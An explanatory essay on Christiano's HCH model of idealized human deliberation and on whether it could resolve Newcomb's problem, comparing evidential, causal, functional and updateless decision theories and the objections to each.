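# Decision theory and anthropic puzzles as tests of idealized human deliberation

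## What HCH is and why unsettled puzzles test it

Idealized deliberation is the reasoning a person would do with far more time, help and information than they have. People use the idea to separate what someone says about a hard question today from what that person would say after properly working it through. In the short post *Humans Consulting HCH*, first published in January 2016, Paul Christiano (2018) turned this loose idea into an exact definition. Researchers in Christiano's field, AI alignment, which tries to build AI systems that do what people want, mostly use HCH as a target, meaning that an AI that answers questions for a person should answer as that person's HCH would.

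An obvious question about such a definition is whether it would settle philosophical problems that no one has solved so far. Two puzzles that have divided careful people for decades serve well as tests. In Newcomb's problem, a person chooses whether to take one box or two after a very accurate predictor of that choice has decided what to put inside. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a person once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and erase her memory in between. Each time she wakes, she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

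### The machine that answers as Hugh would

Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. For any question, the machine returns exactly what Hugh would answer if he had the machine. The definition is deliberately circular. The Hugh whom the machine imitates also has a machine, which imitates a Hugh with a machine, and so on without end. This can be pictured as a tree in which each node is a copy of Hugh working on one question. The copy who answers the original question is the root, and each time a copy consults the machine, a new copy is added below it to answer the new question.

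*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organisation that experimented with splitting up reasoning tasks, uses 351 × 5019 as its example. Suppose Hugh can add but dislikes long multiplication. The root asks the machine for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, and a different copy takes each. The copy with 300 × 5019 asks for 3 × 5019, gets 15,057, puts two zeros on the end and returns 1,505,700. The others return 250,950 and 5,019. The root, the only one who saw the whole problem, adds the three numbers and answers 1,761,669.

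The tree ends only if Hugh is sensible about what he asks. If he passes on every question unchanged, the tree grows forever and nobody does any work, as a commenter called Vaniver noted under Christiano's post. Vaniver illustrated a strategy that succeeds with a mathematical conjecture. The root cannot prove it but sees that it would follow from lemmas A, B and C, so he gives each lemma to a copy, and the copy who gets A may need three smaller lemmas of his own. A copy who is stuck can report that he got nowhere, which is also useful to the copy above him.

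In a chess example from *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano's forerunner of HCH, Hugh wants to know whether White can force a win from some position. For each of White's possible moves, he asks a copy of himself whether White wins from the resulting board. Those copies do the same with the replies, until some copy is looking at a checkmate and reads off the result. If the copies at the bottom are right, so are the ones above them, up to the root, so Hugh can get the right answer without being good at chess.

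In the same essay's mathematics, J is the machine, a function from questions to answers, and R[J] is the function Hugh carries out when he has J on his desk and a few days to think. J reflects Hugh's considered judgment when J = R[J], meaning that Hugh with the machine gives the same answers as the machine alone. Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium, since further reflection changes nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists. Questions and answers are files of at most a gigabyte, so there are finitely many of them, and a J that may answer at random is a finite list of probabilities. Any continuous map from the set of all such lists to itself leaves at least one list unchanged. The theorem does not guarantee that there is only one such J, and there may be several when questions lead back to each other.

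The version described so far is now often called weak HCH. In strong HCH, a copy stays available after he has answered, so that others can send him follow-up questions. Messages can also contain pointers, which are references to a text or to another copy that a node can pass along without opening. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, adds a shared memory that all copies can read and write, and notes that Christiano now means the strong version when he writes "HCH". A tree with pointers can in theory carry out every computation that eventually halts. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* proves this, assuming that each human reliably does any computation of manageable length and that the imitation is perfect. So computing power does not limit HCH. Hugh can have his copies run any program he likes, but he still has to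 judge for himself which programs are worth running and whether to believe the results.

### The help is perfect and Hugh is not

Christiano idealizes the help Hugh gets, but not Hugh himself. Hugh can have as many copies as he wants, every copy imitates him exactly, and their answers come back instantly. Hugh and every copy start with the same education, hunches and blind spots. Each has only a short time to think, a few days in Christiano's early essay and 15 minutes in Ought's version.

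HCH therefore cannot supply facts that Hugh has no means of getting, such as the exact weight of Mars, which is Christiano's example. A more worrying possibility is that Hugh might not know how to use the help. Christiano concedes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, because the child would not know what to ask. He thinks there is a good chance that adults are past the threshold for using such help. An adult thinks to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has time to take in the reply. Christiano calls this universality, and he gives some reasons to hope that adults have it.

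People disagree about how far the hope extends. Under the 2018 post, a commenter called cousin_it asked what a tree of ten levels could do if each copy had one day and could ask ten questions. That makes about 1.1 billion copies, or some three million years of thinking. Christiano guessed that such a tree, with pointers, was in the right range to get from no calculus to general relativity, but added that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* also identifies the copies' short lives as the bottleneck, in a setup where each copy runs for at most one cumulative day.

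Zhu defends the optimists by estimating how much extra time could make up for lower intelligence. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180, who knows only arithmetic, could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and suppose that someone 20 points lower needs 100 years to match each of those years, and so on down. Then a person with an IQ of 120 needs 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, which is two billion. This assumes that a slower thinker can always reach a given insight in some finite time. That is at least plausible for mathematics, because a slower thinker can check a proof once someone has found it. But there is no agreed way to check which theory of rational choice is correct, so there may be no amount of extra time that makes up for lower intelligence.

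### Enlightened judgment, with reservations

Christiano wrote that HCH was the best way he had, for now, to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, and that it had plenty of problems. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of the same text, calls it "a pretty problematic model" but adds that there are few contenders.

HCH stands out for its precision. *Epistemology of HCH* compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal on which what someone truly wants is what they would want if they had all the facts, had time to consider every option and knew themselves well enough to catch their own biases. That proposal describes the goal well but gives no procedure for reaching it, whereas HCH is a procedure. The drawback is that HCH's good qualities have to be argued for. Coherent extrapolated volition is free of bias by definition, but HCH is free of bias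 only if Hugh's copies are good at catching his biases.

*Epistemology of HCH* suggests testing HCH, as a definition of enlightened judgment, against people's intuitions, because there are no examples of enlightened judgment to compare it with. A good definition should be simple and should fit what people confidently think about enlightened judgment in clear cases, for instance that it draws on many perspectives and does not shift without new information. One can then apply the definition to unfamiliar cases, such as the two puzzles.

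Christiano also worried that a fixed point could be a bad one. He imagined an answer V that spreads like a virus, because any copy who reads V answers his own question with V, whatever the question was. If every node returns V, then J = R[J] holds and the "considered judgment" is worthless. He thought this extreme case unlikely, partly because Hugh can answer some questions without consulting anyone, and he expected that copies could scrutinize their own reasoning closely enough to remove errors faster than they introduced them. The milder worry, that a persuasive but wrong argument could win over every copy, is harder to dismiss because they all find the same things persuasive.

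### Four ways deliberation could end

Suppose Hugh's HCH works on one of the puzzles. It may find the right answer, as it does with chess, but only if there is a right answer and Hugh's sense of what counts as a good argument leads towards it.

Deliberation may instead show that the question is confused because its words do not pick out one definite thing to ask about. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* gives the case of someone who values life and comes across a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation. There may be no answer to whether the pattern is alive, and Carlsmith thinks that people should then care less about the question. Finding this out would be a real achievement, though it can disappoint someone who has to act.

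Idealized deliberation may end in lasting disagreement. Carlsmith describes how philosophers revise their judgments about particular cases and their general principles in light of each other until they fit together. People who do this well can still prefer different ways of making everything fit. He thinks it plausible, especially in ethics, that no objectively correct way exists and that the method itself varies from person to person. In HCH, such a disagreement could appear within one tree, when copies report good arguments for both sides and the root cannot combine them, or between two people's trees.

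Or it may return whatever answer Hugh leaned towards at the start, with many arguments added. Richard Kennaway, another commenter under Christiano's post, suspected something close to this of the whole scheme: if the copies only take on smaller pieces of the question, they reach the same answer Hugh would have reached unaided, only faster. That is fine for a long multiplication, but it is a serious problem when Hugh's first hunch shapes all the reasoning that follows.

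A tree that has found the right answer looks the same from the outside as one that has only returned Hugh's initial hunch, because both give a confident verdict and both satisfy J = R[J]. The best check available is to give the same puzzle to someone as careful as Hugh who initially leaned the other way. If the two trees agree, the arguments probably contributed to the answer, although a bias that both people share would also make them agree. If each tree returns the view its person started with, adding more copies to the trees will not help.

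### What the puzzles need, and why they are fair tests

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by one's credence in that result. For example, a ticket might cost 40 cents and pay a dollar if a certain coin landed heads. Someone whose credence in heads is 1/2 expects an average gain of 10 cents (0.5 × $1 − $0.40) and buys the ticket. Someone whose credence is 1/3 expects to lose about 7 cents and does not buy it. One half and one third are also the main rival answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem, so that dispute is about a kind of number that decisions depend on.

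The recipe leaves open whether an act's expected value should reflect results that the act is a sign of but does nothing to cause. Decision theorists, who study how one should choose, disagree about this, and Newcomb's problem is designed so that the answer changes which act has the higher expected value.

The Sleeping Beauty problem is about self-locating uncertainty, which is not knowing which person, copy or moment you are, even if you know what the world is like. If you woke in one of two identical windowless rooms on different floors of a building, a complete description of the building would not tell you which floor you were on. The copies inside HCH, who share all of Hugh's memories, can be in the same position. The central question of anthropic reasoning, or reasoning about one's own existence, is how to set credences in such cases.

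Both puzzles fit in a paragraph, so a copy of Hugh can take in the whole problem in 15 minutes. They also stipulate every relevant fact. HCH could get the weight of Mars wrong because it lacks measurements, but any error on Newcomb's problem comes from the thinking. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* cites probability and decision theory as a case of real philosophical progress, from having no concept of probability, through the study of gambles and expected value, to exact rules for revising beliefs on new evidence. Yet *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* reports that a number of people have worked for a while on fully solving decision theory without success. A method meant to extend human judgment should have something to offer here, even if, as Zhu notes, Christiano's research agenda does not aim at centuries' worth of philosophical progress.

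The puzzles are imperfect tests because they are cleaner than most questions people care about. A Hugh who failed at Newcomb's problem might still give excellent advice on building a bridge. But the puzzles show clearly that philosophy lacks the undisputed results on which every verdict in chess ultimately rests. Someone who would take one box and someone who would take two can check each other's calculations, find no mistake, and still disagree about which calculation to act on. A copy of Hugh at the bottom of the tree has no equivalent of checkmate to settle the question. Like every other copy, he has only his own sense of which one is relevant.

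## Newcomb's problem and the theories that disagree about it

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it in 1963 from a friend of Newcomb's and brought it to other philosophers. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) describes a being who, as far as you know, has never predicted your choices incorrectly, and who has often correctly predicted what other people did in the situation you now face.

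Two boxes are in front of you. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the opaque one (one-boxing). Some time ago, a being predicted your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box and left that box empty if it expected you to two-box. Then it went away, and you know all of this.

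The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use one that is right 99% of the time.

### Two readings of "if"

Under both established theories, the rational choice is the act with the highest expected value. Calculating that value requires the probability of each result if you do the act, and the theories differ over what "if" means.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads "if you do the act" as "given the news that you did it":

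expected value of an act = the sum, over all results, of P(result | act) × value of the result

P(result | act) is the credence you would have in the result after learning that you had done the act. Learning that you had one-boxed would make you 99% sure that the million was there, so the values are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

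An evidential decision theorist takes one box, and would do so even with a much worse predictor. Let r be the predictor's accuracy, and assume it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxing is then worth r × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. These are equal when r is 0.5005, and one-boxing is worth more at any higher accuracy.

Causal decision theory (CDT) reads "if" as being about what the act would bring about:

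expected value of an act = the sum, over all results, of P(result | do(act)) × value of the result

The notation "do(act)" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means that you imagine changing the act and everything the act causes, while leaving the rest of the world as it was. Your choice does not cause the contents of the box, so your credence that the box is full, call it q, is the same whichever act you imagine:

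- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever q is, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes.

### How each side argues

A two-boxer would argue roughly as follows. The million is either in the box or it isn't. If it is, I get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it isn't, I get $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. Taking both leaves me $1,000 better off in either case, so I don't need to know which case I am in to choose. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

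Wolfgang Schwarz, who thinks two-boxing is clearly right, describes a subtler version of the argument in which a friend has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise you to take both boxes. Schwarz argues that you should do what a better-informed friend advises, and since you already know what she would say, the argument works without an actual friend. Carlsmith, who ends up a one-boxer, feels the pull of two-boxing most strongly when he imagines that the predictor was a great-grandfather, long dead and right only 80% of the time, who left the boxes in the family attic. Leaving $1,000 there seems silly, even though the conditional expected values are still $800,000 for one box and $201,000 for two.

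A one-boxer would answer that she wants to know what to expect from each choice. If she takes one box, she should be 99% sure of becoming a millionaire, and if she takes both, 99% sure of leaving with $1,000. She would object that the dominance argument requires her to compare the two acts as if her choice were no evidence of what is in the box, when she knows it is strong evidence.

Both sides accept that dominance arguments sometimes fail. A student might reason that she will either pass tomorrow's exam or fail it, and that either way she would be happier having spent tonight at the cinema. This reasoning fails because studying makes her more likely to pass. Dominance arguments therefore need the background facts to be independent of the act. Two-boxers require only that the act not cause those facts, while one-boxers also require that it not be evidence about them, which it is in Newcomb's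 problem. The dominance argument can't settle the dispute because the two sides disagree about whether it applies. One-boxers also point out that they tend to end up richer, but the two sides disagree about whether that is a fair test.

### Playing against your own copy

The predictor can seem like the source of all the trouble, since no one has ever met such a being. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma against someone who reasons exactly as you do has the same structure, with no predictor in it. You and your copy sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000, which is cooperating, or take $1,000 for yourself, which is defecting. You each care only about your own money. Your winnings are:

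| | Your copy cooperates | Your copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other player does, so a causal decision theorist defects. Her copy does the same, and each gets $1,000. An evidential decision theorist and her copy both cooperate and get $1 million each.

Carlsmith thinks this case shows that CDT is wrong. In his version, you are a deterministic computer program, and an exact copy of you runs light-years away on identical inputs. You and your copy must make the same choice, so the two cells of the table in which you choose differently are impossible. He objects that a causal decision theorist still bases her choice on those cells. If she starts out 99% sure that her copy will defect, she values cooperating at $10,000, even though she knows she will get $1 million if she cooperates.

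Carlsmith then gives you and your copy a whiteboard each. You can put any message you like on your copy's board by writing it on your own, though no signal passes between the rooms. He calls this control and distinguishes it from change, since you don't replace one message on the other board with another. But in a deterministic world, you can't change the future in that sense either, because the past and the laws of nature have already fixed it. If people still control what they do tomorrow, Carlsmith sees no good reason to limit their control to what they cause. It would extend even to some facts about the past, such as what a copy made on Monday was always going to do on Friday.

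A causal decision theorist can accept the whiteboard example and still deny that this kind of control should guide choice. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) holds that defecting is rational, though he grants that people who cooperate do better. He would rather build an agent who follows CDT and cares about others, because someone who cares as much about her copy's payoff as about her own has an ordinary causal reason to cooperate. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that defecting can be the right act even if you should be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance because other people can often tell what sort of person you are.

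The case doesn't depend on exact copying. By the same arithmetic as with the boxes, cooperating has the higher conditional expected value once the other player matches your choice more than 50.05% of the time. In a discussion under his post, Schwarz considers a case without copies. Three pilots steer a plane by majority vote, and they reason alike from the same data. They should fly on unless cosmic radiation has damaged one pilot's judgment, in which case they should divert. If you are one of the pilots and the other two agree, your vote makes no difference. If they disagree, radiation has probably affected one of them, so you should vote to divert. On causal grounds, then, voting to divert is never worse, and if all three pilots reason this way, they will divert every flight, even though the risk is tiny. Under EDT, they fly on. Schwarz is generally unimpressed by counterexamples to CDT,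 but he called this one perplexing at first glance.

### The smoking lesion

In the standard case against EDT, the evidence an act provides seems useless. Smoking does not cause cancer in this case, but a lesion makes some people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000.

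If smoking is as good a sign of the lesion as two-boxing was of an empty box, the conditional expected values are again $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. An evidential decision theorist therefore refrains, although this does nothing to protect her, while a causal decision theorist smokes. Lewis called the evidential theorist's approach managing the news.

The main reply is the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. The lesion can influence your choice only by making you want to smoke, and you can notice that desire, the "tickle", before you choose. Once you have noticed it, smoking gives you no further evidence that you have the lesion. If the craving makes you certain that you have the lesion, your chance of cancer is 99% whether or not you smoke. Smoking is then worth $11,000 and refraining is worth $10,000, so smoking is the rational choice under EDT.

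The same defence also applies to Newcomb's problem. If you know your own inclinations completely, and the predictor worked from those inclinations, then your final choice gives you no new evidence about what is in the opaque box. EDT with this defence therefore takes both boxes, as Yudkowsky and Soares note. Whether it must do so depends on how much of the predictor's evidence you can learn by introspection, which the problem as usually stated doesn't specify.

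They also think the lesion case is badly confused. It requires people to choose without knowing their own desires, and if everyone followed EDT, no one would smoke and there would be no correlation to worry about. They prefer a case they call XOR blackmail. A rumour says that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether this is true and sends you a letter only if exactly one of two things holds: the rumour is false and you will pay her $1,000 on reading the letter, or it is true and you will not pay. Once the letter arrives, paying proves that you have no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays, even if she knows all her own motives. But the termites are either in the house or not, and paying does not change that.

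It is debatable how much weight this deserves, since nobody gets such letters. Arif Ahmed, who wrote a book-length defence of EDT, argues that the only realistic Newcomb-like problems are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Schwarz comments that in those cases neither theory's answer is obviously wrong.

### Choosing the output of a procedure

Many people would like to take one box and also to smoke. To show that these choices are consistent, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal decision theorist two binding commitments in advance. One would make her take one box and would take effect before the prediction, and the other would stop her from smoking. She would accept the first, because it would cause the predictor to fill the box, and refuse the second, because it would not make her healthier. So the predictor and the lesion differ in some relevant way, which Yudkowsky and Soares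 explain by saying that the predictor has a model of how she decides and the lesion does not.

Functional decision theory (FDT) builds on this difference. On Newcomb's problem, it works as follows:

1. You think of your choice as the output of a procedure, a fixed function that takes in your beliefs and goals and returns an act.
2. You work out what else depends on that procedure. Here, it operates in your head, and the predictor has an accurate model of it.
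3. For each act, you suppose that the procedure returns that act. You change everything that depends on the output, including the prediction, and leave the rest of the world alone.
4. You compare the results. If the procedure returns "one box", the million is there with 99% probability, which makes $990,000. If it returns "two boxes", the probability is 1%, which makes $11,000. So you take one box.

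The formula is the same as CDT's, except that "do(act)" becomes "do(the procedure returns this act)". In the smoking lesion case, the cancer does not depend on what your procedure returns, so its probability is the same under both suppositions and you smoke. In the dilemma against your copy, you cooperate because your copy runs the same procedure.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of link subjunctive dependence and explain it with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's result, but you can't sensibly imagine one correctly showing a different answer while the other stays the same. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and you can easily imagine one being green.

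Someone who follows FDT is almost certain that she will one-box, so she is about 99% sure that the opaque box is full. She still leaves the extra $1,000, because to evaluate taking both boxes she has to imagine her procedure returning "two boxes", and in that situation the opaque box is probably empty. This reasoning doesn't require signals to travel back in time.

### "If my procedure had returned something else"

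Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later presented the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Schwarz published his objections, the most serious of which concerns step 3.

Suppose your procedure in fact returns "one box". If the procedure is a mathematical function, this is a mathematical truth, just as 6288 + 1048 = 7336 is, so supposing that it returns "two boxes" is supposing something mathematically impossible. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, but in such proofs everything follows from the false supposition. By that reasoning, if the procedure returned "two boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Schwarz knows of no good account of supposing impossible things that avoids this result. He adds that your credences under such a supposition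 would break the laws of probability, because you would be certain of basic arithmetic and also of something that arithmetic rules out.

It is also unclear how much else should change. In Schwarz's Procreation case, you know that having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you would probably not exist, and you prefer a miserable existence to none. So FDT recommends having children. A commenter objected that the father's choice cannot have been the same, because his existence did not depend on it in the way yours does. Schwarz replied that you need only have reason to believe it was the same, and that he was open to correction but would need to see FDT properly applied to the case. That is a fair request, but it is hard to meet without the missing account of step 3.

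Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they lack a satisfactory account of how to reason from logically impossible suppositions, and they call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. But they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though its falsity may well be logically impossible, and people are fairly good at thinking about how their choices bear on other people's predictions. The comparison helps most while you are still undecided, because the output of your procedure is then an open question, like the conjecture. It helps less with someone already nearly certain that she will one-box, as they say a follower of FDT is.

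Schwarz suggests the simpler supposition that you are the kind of agent who takes two boxes. Such agents could exist, so this involves no impossible mathematics, and he does not see why Yudkowsky and Soares avoided it.

Abram Demski, who works on theories of this family, gives a different defence in his comments on MacAskill's post. He accepts that the difficulty would look damning if another theory could avoid it, but he thinks none can. A computer program's choice follows logically from its code, so on any theory, asking what would happen if it chose otherwise means asking about something impossible. CDT also starts from a given account of what causes what. This is a good point about idealized agents, but the difficulty is still not equal for the two theories, because Pearl has explained how to work out causes from observation and experiment, and Yudkowsky and Soares say there is no comparable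 method for subjunctive dependence.

### When two systems run the same procedure

MacAskill's objections concern step 2. A predictor doesn't need to model your reasoning. Perhaps Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor only checks where you are from. Then the prediction relies only on a statistical regularity, like the link between smoking and the lesion, and a follower of FDT takes both boxes. But the original appeal of one-boxing did not seem to depend on how the predictor worked. Demski replies that it isn't clear that one should one-box with such a crude predictor. He adds that there might be a reason nationality predicts the choice. Perhaps you and a tenth of your compatriots lean towards two-boxing because of a fairy tale you all read as children. If you had decided differently, some of them might have too, though perhaps not enough to change the prediction.

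MacAskill also imagines turning a simple physical process, step by step, into a predictor. At some point, a tiny change would switch FDT's recommendation from taking two boxes to taking one, which he finds implausible. Demski answers that any theory based on expected value has such tipping points, since a tiny change in the numbers can make a different act best.

Demski finds MacAskill's next objection harder, and calls it obviously a big challenge. Take two calculators that are identical except that the second shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. They compute different functions if the sign means the same thing on both, but the same function if the second comes from a place where a minus sign marks a positive number. MacAskill thinks that no further fact settles which function the second calculator computes, and so no fact settles whether a predictor is running your procedure.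 Demski replies that people need such facts anyway, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering, which he takes to depend on the computation inside it. That reply will only persuade people who share this view of minds. The objection is weakest when the predictor runs an exact copy of you, because any interpretation that fits one of two identical machines also fits the other.

### What the parties agree on and what they dispute

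Everyone in the debate accepts the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. They also agree that taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there but does not cause it to be there. James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, wrote that the theories agree about how to value prospects and differ over "the correct epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate acts.

That leaves the question of which "if" should guide choice, and we can't settle it by looking at ordinary language. Suppose the opaque box is empty. Schwarz thinks it natural to say that if you took only that box, you would get nothing. He allows another reading when the predictor is very reliable, on which you reason back from the act to what must have come before it and conclude that you would get a million. Even defenders of CDT disagree about how to understand their own "if". In a deterministic world, if you had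 chosen differently, either some law of nature would have failed or the universe would have started out differently, and both sound wrong. Schwarz discusses an attempt by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow to avoid both conclusions, but isn't convinced by it.

More deliberation could clarify what each answer commits a person to. Someone who adopts the tickle defence should know that she may have to give up one-boxing, and someone who adopts FDT should know that she needs an account of impossible suppositions. But a person must still decide which of these drawbacks to accept. Schwarz considered a blackmail case in which FDT implies that the victim should not pay. He thought this advice was insane, but acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares could prove their judgment right from neutral premises.

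## Updateless choice and how much of what it learns an agent should set aside

The theories in the last section disagree about what to suppose when you imagine doing an act. You also have to decide whether to calculate with the beliefs you have now or the ones you had before you learned something. Two cases have made some people doubt that you should always use your current beliefs, though these seem obviously better because they take more evidence into account.

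### Paying after the coin has landed

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 post on the online forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov imagines a being called Omega that never lies and can predict exactly what you would do. Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You will never see Omega again, and nothing else depends on what you do.

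Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying loses you $100 for no return. If you had known about the game in advance, you would gladly have signed a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing. But Nesov stipulates that you first hear of the game after the coin has landed.

A commenter on the post offered a more ordinary version. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Should you give Bob his $100 back? Some who replied thought you should. Others objected that Bob is a friend you want to encourage, and that he might have given you the prize whether or not you were the sort of person to repay him. Those differences make it easier to pay Bob than to pay Omega.

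The other case is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are stranded in a desert, and a driver who can read your mind will take you to town only if you will pay him when you get there. In a discussion under AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), being left in the desert is worth 0, reaching town is worth 10, and paying costs 1. Once in town, you get 10 if you keep your money and 9 if you pay. But people who would keep their money never get to town, so they get 0.

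A causal decision theorist refuses to pay in both cases, because paying causes nothing good. An evidential decision theorist also refuses, because she already knows how the coin landed, or that she is safely in town, so paying gives her no further evidence about either. Yet before the toss, or while still in the desert, both would want to commit to paying.

The hitchhiker who pays is at least better off in the actual world, but the person who pays Omega is not, because she would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed the other way. So someone could pay the driver and still think it absurd to pay Omega.

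### Choosing a policy once

Wei Dai, another writer on LessWrong, proposed a theory on which you pay in both cases, later called updateless decision theory (UDT). Anthropic reasoning first led him toward the idea, as he recalled in a comment under his post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), and he then found that it also handled Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma against a copy and Nesov's case.

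Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks you to imagine that you are an AI's decision-making program. You know your own code, receive all your memories and sensory data as input, and have to return an output. You can think of the universe as a larger program that runs yours. As in FDT, your choice of output holds wherever your program receives this input, including in a predictor's model of you. You pick the output that makes the whole collection of possible universes go best, giving each universe a fixed weight.

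Dai models Omega's game as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. If it is disposed to pay, it ends with nothing when Omega asks for the money and with $10,100 when the coin lands the other way, an average of $5,050. If it is disposed to refuse, it ends with $100 either way. So it pays, and its average gain over refusing is the same $4,950.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version, in which you choose a whole policy instead of an output for the input you happen to have received. A policy f is a complete list of what to do on every possible input:

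expected value of f = the sum, over all possible histories E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

M(f, E) is the probability of the history E if you follow the policy f, and U(E) is how much you value that history. You use these to calculate the best policy before you receive any input, and then you follow it. The probabilities you start with are your prior, and you never update them. Choosing the whole policy at once helps when copies of you have to coordinate. If one copy sees "1", another sees "2", and they win only by giving different answers, neither can find the right answer by considering its own input alone.

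Despite the name, an updateless agent can still use evidence, as an example from Dai shows. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the program states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that comes out. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red balls left, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Someone who updated in the ordinary way would state the same numbers. Omega's game is different because what you would do on tails affects what you get on heads.

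People who agree on all this arithmetic can still disagree about whether to pay. AlephNeil derives UDT from philosophical views that include the claim that every outcome of a random event happens in some parallel universe. If so, your $100 buys $10,000 for another version of you. Nesov added a postscript to block this reasoning, specifying that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds. Another commenter argued that if you want to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens, you had better do X when Y happens. But someone who shares MacAskill's view of the dilemma against a copy can agree that it is better to be someone who pays and still think that paying is a mistake.

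### Which prior, and from what moment

If you decide today to be updateless, you might mean that from now on you will follow the policy that looks best by today's beliefs. You would then pay Omega if it tossed a coin next week, but not if it told you about a coin that you already knew had landed tails. Or you might mean that you should follow the policy that looked best by some earlier set of beliefs, perhaps a prior that contains no information about the world.

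The usual argument for paying, that you would have wanted to commit yourself, supports the modest version better. In the comments on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), several people discussed sophisticated choice, an established theory of planning in which a chooser predicts what she will later do and plans around it. She knows she won't pay Omega, so she never makes a plan that she goes on to break. Dai replied that, before hearing how the coin landed, she would still turn herself into a payer if she could, so she would not endorse her own way of choosing. But a person who already knows the result has no such wish. Another commenter asked why needing commitments should count against a theory, and said Soto would beg the question if he defined a stable theory as one that doesn't need them.

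An agent that sets aside everything it has learned needs a prior over everything that could exist. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, cousin_it (2010) describes this prior as a set of weights on possible universes that you never change. In the most general version, the weights come from the Solomonoff prior, which covers every computer program that could generate a universe and gives less weight to longer programs. cousin_it does not regard this choice of prior as part of UDT, since the same rule works with any prior. Nobody can calculate the Solomonoff prior. As the commenter JGWeissman pointed out, people give heads and tails equal weight in Omega's game because they see no reason why the ideal prior would favour either, so the 50% in the calculation is a guess about the weights that prior would assign.

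A commenter called Caspian showed that the choice matters a great deal by imagining No-mega, a being as honest as Omega that gives you $10,000 if you would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose that you will meet exactly one of them, and that p is the probability that it is No-mega. Payers expect $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusers expect $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. One reply was that once you meet Omega, you know that it exists, while No-mega remains hypothetical, but this relies on updating. A better reply is that your prior should already treat "I meet Omega" as much more probable than "I meet Omega while No-mega is watching". This is plausible, but it makes your decision depend on the probabilities your prior assigns to beings that no one has ever met.

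*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) raises a harder case. You have paid Omega. It comes back a week later, offers the same deal and tells you that it is using the same toss as last week. By your prior, heads and tails are still equally likely, so you pay again. If it came every week, you would pay $5,200 a year over a coin that you know landed tails. Someone fully committed to her prior can reply that heads would have brought her $10,000 a week. But this is a strange way to treat a coin that landed years ago, and if her prior was badly mistaken, she would have no way to recover. Demski and others therefore look for a middle way. According to LessWrong's reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he edited in May 2026, UDT works well on well-defined problems that had a high probability in the prior, but in some senses it fails to learn.

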